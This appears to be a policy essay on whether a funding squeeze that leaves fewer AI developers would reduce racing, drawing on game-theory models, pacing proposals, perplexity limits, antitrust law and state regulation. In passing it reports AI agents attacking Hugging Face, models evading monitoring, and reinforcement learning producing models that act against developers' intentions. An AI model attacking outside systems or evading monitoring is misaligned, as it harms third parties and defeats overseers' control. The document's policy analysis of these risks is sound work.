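Of the three tests, the credit crisis most resembles an AI funding squeeze, but it is also the weakest. Injury rates at the affected companies were already following a different trend from those at other companies before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw adjusted for this and for other differences one at a time, and the effect mostly remained. The oil result rests on only 19 companies.

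Lenders can also cause cuts directly. Many loans have covenants, conditions such as a limit on the borrower's debt. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment, which gives it influence over how the company operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse when creditors used this influence to cut costs.

#### How much of this applies to AI

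These findings make it likely that a sudden loss of money would also hurt safety at AI labs, but the percentages don't apply to them, because low profits usually meant trouble at an airline, while AI labs plan to make losses. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was bigger than its revenue, which is far outside the range Rose's estimates could cover. The companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study that unexpectedly lost cash are a better comparison.

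AI labs also have more freedom to cut safety work than airlines and many other employers do. The Federal Aviation Administration sets minimum safety standards for airlines, whatever their finances. Workplace injuries cost employers money, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more injuries were worth less. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who have no dealings with the company that made it, so the company has less reason of its own to prevent that harm.

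On the other hand, many safety specialists at AI labs could easily find other work. Their departures would be public and embarrassing, and would attract much more attention than delayed maintenance at a factory.

### Evidence from AI companies

AI companies have cut or reorganized safety teams several times, but none of the known cases clearly resulted from a shortage of money.

In October 2026, Meta let go of employees it had hired four months earlier from Virtue AI, a safety startup. Meta blamed clashing work styles and said it remained focused on safety (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). It was spending well over $100 billion a year on capital projects, so it could have afforded to keep the employees.

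OpenAI needs outside money, which makes changes to its safety teams harder to interpret. In July 2026, it combined safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the team's work went to senior staff in other teams, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

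If the report is right, OpenAI's planned listing played a part in the reorganization. That connects the reorganization to the company's finances, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was saving money, since nobody appears to have lost a job. The reorganization also came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which could have prompted it regardless of the company's finances.

In October, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time, but it loses more than $3 billion a month, so saving a few salaries would make no difference to its finances.

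OpenAI also took on new safety costs while making those losses. In August, a month before it began seeking $30 billion from investors, it paused some frontier training and disclosed the 20% cost of its new monitoring. It may have wanted to reassure customers and officials after the Hugging Face attack, but its example still shows that a company that needs outside money can decide to spend more on safety.

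Safety researchers can run short of computing power even when money is plentiful. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI broke up the team that month, while investors were eager to fund the company.

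Changes to developers' safety frameworks seem to result more from competition than from a lack of money. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes Anthropic's decision to loosen its framework in February 2026 to competitive pressure. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) also saw the race between labs, companies and countries as the obstacle to safety.

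#### Saying no to the Pentagon

Money can help a lab keep its own rules, as Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions shows. The contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon also blacklisted the company, which put its sales to defense contractors at risk. A federal judge did not rule the blacklisting unlawful until August, according to Voss, so Anthropic faced months of uncertainty.

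OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same week it announced $110 billion of new investment, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for that decision. Refusing such an agreement would be harder in a squeeze. A lab with a few months of cash might not survive until a court ruled in its favor, and new investors might hesitate to fund a company in a dispute with the government.

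## Whether fewer developers would race less

AI companies that loosened their safety frameworks seem to have done so mainly because of their competitors. If a funding squeeze removed some of those competitors, the others might feel less pressure to hurry. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other developer paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

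Getting every developer to slow down seems easier with two or three than with six. But two developers that are almost level may have more reason to hurry than six with a clear leader. In most mathematical models of this problem, competition makes development riskier, but the results differ on whether two competitors are safer than six.

### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

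For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It beats a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.2. The winner has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

How much a team will risk also depends on its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing to another team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

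Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by an amount that doesn't depend on how many teams there are. But the extra danger from its own AI matters only if it wins, and with six equal teams it wins only one time in six. More teams therefore give each one less reason to be careful. For n teams with enmity e and a maximum capability of µ:

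risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

The risk is zero if this value is negative. A higher µ lowers the risk because skill then affects who wins the race more than cutting corners does.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

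| Teams | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Fewer teams means less risk in every column. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. More teams then means less risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a maximum capability of 10 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 0.75% with two teams and 0.03% with six. Both risks in this example are tiny, so the exception gives little reason to want more teams.

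The table also shows that information raises the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues call counterintuitive. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that learns someone is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity and maximum capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

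### How far ahead the leader is

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader always wins, and its safety level depends only on its lead over the second-best team:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.2. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.1, which would give it a 10% chance of a success it values at 1. If it lets the leader win, the leader has a 20% chance of success, which the second team values at 0.5, so the two options are worth the same. If the leader took any more care, the second team would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, it could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be only 20%.

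So two teams that are 0.1 apart in capability are far more dangerous than six teams whose leader is 0.4 ahead of the next. With random capabilities, fewer teams tend to be further apart. The average lead is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a seventh with six, which is why the number of teams seems to matter so much in the last column of the table. But a funding squeeze doesn't remove developers at random, so it could leave two close competitors as easily as one clear leader.

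*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result with two firms that can see each other's progress. Each firm stops developing for good when the extra profit from a better model no longer justifies the extra risk of a disaster that would destroy both firms. A firm with a close competitor can gain market share as well as a better product, so it has more reason to continue. With one set of illustrative parameters from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm whose competitor never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of development time, while two firms with equal progress could continue to about 3.5.

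### The price of one more month

A lead can also be valuable without being decisive. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled labs that improve their odds of winning a commercial prize by finishing sooner. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab puts all of them out of business.

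Gan calculated a hurdle for each lab, which is how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before the lab accepts it. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole advantage of finishing early but counts only its own share of the danger, a third if there are three labs. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab loses its chance at the prize. The hurdles are:

common rule: r

racing lab: n × r + κ × (n − 1) × π

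Here r is the monthly discount rate (how much less the lab values money a month later), κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Gan calls the difference the racing wedge. The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period and isn't quite the same as a probability.

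Each additional lab makes restraint harder, because every lab then takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has one more competitor to take the prize from.

| Labs | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
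| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while the common rule lowers it by 69. But the common rule almost stops capability research for years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, only slightly lower than with two racing labs. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two respond freely, those two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a slightly smaller reduction than from the 12-month rule or from having only two labs.

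The labs in this table spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If all three had to spend 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75.0% to 53.6%. Part of the benefit disappears because the labs take computing power away from customers and race faster. Adding a common rule on speed to this requirement would lower the chance to 4.1%.

#### Where these numbers come from

The 75% is an assumption, as in Gan's model of safety research. It comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, as do the three labs, the 18-month takeoff and a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that each lab keeps its research share constant, that earnings from customers during the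 takeoff don't affect its choice, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The effect is in the same direction, but racing adds much less risk. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of a head start would make labs race as fast as Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, but these aren't estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future.

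The effect of the number of labs also depends on how the danger from each lab combines. In the table, two labs working at a given pace are as dangerous in total as four. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, because the reward for a head start peaks at three labs. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

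Open publication would have the same effect on speed as a common rule, even with many labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. But in practice labs keep much of their research secret, and publication would also help foreign competitors.

### When two competitors are the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In this model, each developer decides how far to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown limit it destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted technology, so a developer that is stricter than its competitors loses business without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up with the same restrictions,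 and the one most eager to win determines how strict these can be.

The pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to:

(n − 1) × π ÷ (n × (n + π))

In this formula, π measures how much the most eager developer values winning compared with what it would lose in a catastrophe. It isn't a share of the industry's value. If winning is worth half as much as that loss, the pressure is 0.10 with two developers, 0.095 with three and 0.064 with six. The pressure falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors.

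Polborn notes that the result holds only if π is fairly small. By the formula, two developers are worse than three only if winning is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth ten times that loss, the pressure rises from 0.42 with two developers to 0.52 with six. Two may therefore be the worst number when the developers are companies like Google and Microsoft, which have large businesses to protect, but not when they are startups with little else to lose.

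*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding competitors makes the outcome worse because, with the same total resources, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety. This effect couldn't appear in Polborn's earlier model, where restrictions placed no direct burden on firms.

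In the later model, more resources per firm always bring powerful AI sooner, but they can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can afford both safety and speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work. If that is right, a funding squeeze that leaves few developers would make them more careful by reducing their number, but less careful by shrinking their budgets.

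### When two firms slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show that even two firms may race forever. In their model, each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and safety knowledge advances more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety researchers can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

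What the firms do depends on the yearly risk, on how fast safety knowledge advances and on how progress affects profits. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's full speed. A firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at rate α, and its competitor's lowers them at rate β. In the simplest version, where the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are:

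- If the risk is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't keep pacing themselves.
- If the risk is between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, they may either race or pace.
- If the risk is above (1 − g) × α, they can pace, and racing at all times is no longer stable.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10% a year, its competitor's progress lowers them by 6%, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. The two limits are then 2% and 5% a year. At a risk of 1%, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing. At 3%, both would earn more by pacing, but a firm that expects its competitor to race will race too. At 6%, a firm earns more by slowing down at least briefly, even if its competitor doesn't.

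The leader sometimes has to pause and let the other firm catch up before the two can slow down together. It will do this only if safety research isn't too far behind. Otherwise, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing even when the risk is high.

Danger therefore encourages restraint in this model, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it can do the opposite. In that paper's model, the winner gets a decisive advantage and everyone else gets little. Developers then release their systems as fast as possible, even when they expect to lose on average by doing so, and they do this under a wider range of conditions when the potential catastrophe is worse. The two papers differ because they make different assumptions about whether the company in second place keeps anything worth protecting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it still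 earns profits, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors still find customers today. That could change if one developer's AI could improve itself much faster than anyone else's.

#### Why seeing a competitor's progress can help

Fudenberg and Koh find in both papers that secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose two firms have been pacing at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If its competitor takes six months to notice, the faster firm has gained three months of full-speed work. At a middling level of risk, pacing lasts only if firms detect such moves quickly enough. *Racing to Ruin* adds that if detection is slow or a firm doubts that its competitor is rational, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

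Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information raises the risk, but in their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too, which is closer to the situation of companies that release several models a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by revealing progress that a company hasn't yet made public.

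### A simple game of repeated restraint

Economists use repeated games to study how companies keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) puts the number of competitors first among the factors it examines. The same reasoning can apply to developers that hold back from racing.

Suppose n equal developers pace themselves and share a prize worth 1 each year. A developer that starts racing takes the whole prize for one year, after which cooperation ends and no one earns anything. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar next year is worth to a developer today.

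value of pacing = (1/n) ÷ (1 − δ)

value of breaking ranks = 1

Pacing is at least as good as racing if δ is 1 − 1/n or more. The minimum δ is 0.83 for six developers, 0.67 for three and 0.50 for two. With fewer developers, each already gets a larger share of the prize and has less to gain by taking the rest.

A company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.91, so even six patient developers would keep pacing in this example. The number matters more when something else weakens their cooperation, such as secrecy. If a developer can take the whole prize for several years before the others notice, the minimum δ rises:

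| Developers | Others notice after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Two developers that need four years to notice cheating must be about as patient as six that notice within a year.

Unequal shares can also outweigh the benefit of having fewer developers. If two developers split the prize 90 to 10, the smaller one keeps pacing only if its δ is at least 0.90, which is higher than six equal developers need. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) point out that more concentrated industries may be less symmetric and so, all else equal, less prone to collusion.

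The example assumes that even the smaller developer could take the whole prize, which is why it appears to conflict with the earlier result that a large lead makes a race safer. If the smaller developer could take only 15% for one year, it would keep pacing with a δ as low as 0.33. A weak competitor therefore threatens cooperation only if it has a realistic chance of overtaking the leader.

Pacing is hardest to sustain when there is a decisive final prize. If one of n equal developers can break ranks and keep the whole prize forever, doing so is worth n times as much as pacing, however patient the developers are. Only the danger to itself could then hold a developer back. Two developers would keep pacing if breaking ranks had at least a 50% chance of destroying the prize, while six would need at least an 83% chance. Pacing is therefore easier to sustain with two developers than with six,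 but even with two, each would have to believe that breaking ranks was an enormous risk.

### What else a squeeze would change

These comparisons change the number of developers and hold almost everything else constant, but a funding squeeze would change other things too. Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much those changes could matter. In the table below, the prize starts at three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, as in Gan's baseline.

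| Situation | Racing hurdle |
| --- | --- |
| Three labs before the squeeze | 8.3% |
| Two labs, nothing else changes | 5.0% |
| Two labs that discount the future by 1% a month instead of 0.25% | 6.5% |
| Two labs and a prize twice as large | 6.1% |
| Two labs and a head start that matters twice as much | 9.5% |
| Two labs and all three of these changes | 13.3% |
| Two labs with three times as much to lose | 3.0% |

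The prize could grow if failed competitors' customers moved to the survivors, or shrink if investors and customers lost interest in AI. A head start might matter more if investors would fund only the leader, and two labs could then race harder than three did before. But Google, Microsoft and Meta have large businesses outside AI that a catastrophe could destroy, so they would have more reason to hold back than the last row alone suggests for a typical lab.

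Developers would probably become less patient during a squeeze. Higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) showed that cooperation on prices depends on how much rates fluctuate as well as on their level. A lab that might not survive has even less reason to value later years. If it discounts next year's profits by 5% and has a 40% chance of failing before then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. That is high enough for pacing between two developers in the simple game, but not among three. The most dangerous time could therefore be before the number of developers falls, while weak labs are still trying to survive. Afterward, the remaining developers might be more patient than the original group, because those with large reserves or other profits are the most likely to last.

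Cuts to safety research would make pacing harder too. In the earlier example with two firms, pacing required a risk of at least 2% a year. If a squeeze slowed safety progress from 50% to 30% of full speed, that minimum would rise to 2.8%, and two firms facing a risk of 2.5% could no longer pace themselves.

The gaps between developers may matter most, and they depend on who leaves. If SpaceX rented out its chips and stopped training frontier versions of Grok, there would be one fewer developer, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would be as close together as before. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the exit of a distant follower changes nothing if every developer's capability is known. In Polborn's model, it matters more if that follower was also the developer most eager to win. If OpenAI stopped frontier work, the leader's margin might grow. But if Microsoft took over OpenAI's models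 and research team, as in the narrow line-up, a close competitor would remain, with far more money.

A long slump that left only the hyperscalers might give Google a comfortable lead, since Meta reached the frontier only recently and Microsoft's own models started well behind. Google could then be more careful without losing its lead, though the models of AI races don't imply that it would be if it cared little about the danger. The lead would disappear if Chinese developers caught up during the slump.

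## Whether a few survivors could be held to an agreement, and the power they would have

Developers could slow down together because they agreed to, or because a government made them. An agreement among companies works only if every important developer joins and keeps its word. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five developers, 73% with three and 81% with two. A government doesn't need the companies' consent, but it needs inspectors who can tell whether the companies are following the rules, and penalties it is willing to use. Having fewer companies makes inspection cheaper, but it can also make a government reluctant to punish any of them.

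A shakeout would supply some of what a slowdown requires:

| Requirement | Agreement among companies | Government rule | Effect of a shakeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared aims | Every important developer must want to slow down | Enough lawmakers must want it | Depends on which companies leave |
| A measurable limit | The companies must trust the measure | Courts must be able to apply it | Little |
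| Verification | The companies must let outsiders in | Inspectors can demand access | Fewer companies to check |
| A penalty | Rivals can complain or start racing again | Fines, or an order to withdraw a model | Customers have fewer substitutes for a company that breaks the rules |
| No outsider able to overtake | Everyone near the frontier must join | Foreign developers may be out of reach | Fewer American outsiders, but as many foreign ones |

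### The pacing proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage once they were more capable. He committed Anthropic only to hosting evaluators. The limits on speed would require other companies to join and, in some forms, the government to help with legal obstacles.

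His rivals answered quickly. Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026) quotes Sam Altman agreeing that developers needed to pace the frontier and promising evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk agreed too, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Fudenberg and Koh count Demis Hassabis among the supporters. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

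On September 29 the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

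All five developers in the broad line-up are signatories, so five competitors can agree on controls and audits, but they haven't agreed on how fast to develop AI. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) wrote in November that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice or how to enforce it. Having fewer companies wouldn't solve that problem.

Some of these companies have cooperated on safety for longer through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. By 2025 Amazon and Meta had joined but xAI hadn't, according to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Forum funds independent safety research, and its members voluntarily share some information. They have published few details of how they do this, so it is hard to judge what the sharing has achieved. The Forum does show that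 rivals can cooperate for years on work that doesn't slow any of them down.

### A limit that everyone can measure

OpenAI's chief scientist made the most concrete proposal for a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and if the probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

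Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

The surviving developers might have little time to negotiate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If Pachocki's range refers to the same test data, OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross it at the old rate and would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

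Comparing companies is also difficult because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. The second model looks much closer to the limit, even though it predicts the document no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

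Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss doesn't measure what models learn after the first stage of training, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward them for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

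Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track each finished model's overall capability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already proposed in September publishing how much of its research AI does, how well its agents are overseen and how it divides its computing power. A company could probably manipulate any one of these measures, but manipulating all of them would be harder.

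*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could cheat on a perplexity limit. The developer could train a model never to produce the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing a Z, even if the model were extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Developers could also keep inventing better training methods without using them. If one company then broke the agreement, or a thief stole the methods, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the agreement.

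Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help if a reasonable third party settled disputes. Pachocki didn't say who that would be. A shakeout would leave fewer training methods to compare and fewer companies from which unused methods could leak, but the survivors would need an auditor and a judge just as much, even if only two remained instead of five.

### Checking and punishing

The clearest advantage of having few developers is that an agreement would be easier to verify. Anthropic hosts six METR employees. If every developer hosted a team of that size, five developers would need 30 evaluators and three would need 18. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them already work for the developers.

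Even good access doesn't guarantee clear answers. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic later removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The parties to a pacing agreement could adopt the same rule, so each would at least know when another was hiding something important.

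If an evaluator found cheating, the other companies could do little about it. They could publish the finding, or they could start racing again, which would punish everyone. They couldn't sue, because courts won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. Cloud companies could do more, by refusing to supply a lab that broke the agreement. But competitors that agreed to cut off another company would risk an antitrust case, and each supplier would lose a large customer. Refusing supply also wouldn't work if only the hyperscalers survived, because Google, Meta and Microsoft can all run their own data centers.

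### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn some automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead identifies four possible problems for cooperation between labs: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. A joint slowdown would look most like a restriction of output, because customers would get fewer or less capable models than they would under competition.

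The companies couldn't easily defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was bad for an industry.

Companies can also use safety research as a cover for delay. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. That case might make a judge suspicious of AI companies that asked to slow down together. However, the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety improvement, while AI developers would be delaying the source of the danger.

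Shared safety research is much easier to defend, because each company stays free to release its models. Felstead's examples include testing each other's models, reporting incidents, exchanging safety methods and pooling computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Federal law already requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures instead of condemning them automatically. If the companies notify the government in advance, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple.

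A promise to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold serves safety directly but also restricts output. It would probably be easier to defend if it covered only models that had failed a specific test and if an outside body decided when the pause ended.

A shakeout could make the legal problem worse. The antitrust agencies said in guidelines published in 2000 that they wouldn't normally challenge a joint research project if at least three other independent groups were able to do similar research. Any two of five frontier developers could have worked together under that rule, but if there were only four, a partnership of two would have left one too few outside it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024, so companies no longer have even that assurance. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a case may deter labs from cooperating, and Anthropic asked regulators for clearer guidance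 in 2024.

Antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own. Others may follow its example as long as they haven't agreed to, and this is easier when there are only a few companies and they can watch each other closely. Kaplan says labs could adopt Pachocki's limits individually. Publicly inviting competitors to slow down is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused the advertising company Valassis of using a call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war.

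Companies are also free to lobby together for a law requiring them all to slow down. That is the safest way to reach a joint limit, because a government order wouldn't depend on an agreement between competitors. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend existing protections for information sharing and joint research to AI safety. An antitrust exemption for agreements on the pace of development would need tight wording, so that companies that met to discuss danger thresholds couldn't also discuss prices.

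### Regulating a few companies or many

State laws already impose some duties on frontier developers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 already has similar requirements but allows 15 days to report an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing and don't limit how fast they develop new models.

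Their penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which Alphabet's operations bring in about every three minutes. The European Union, however, can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. In 2025, the maximum would have been about $12 billion for Alphabet and about $140 million for Anthropic. Fines based on total revenue are therefore heavy for a diversified company, even if AI is a small part of its business.

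In June 2026 Amodei, whose company had supported all three state laws, argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical tests for frontier models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about states and liability, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

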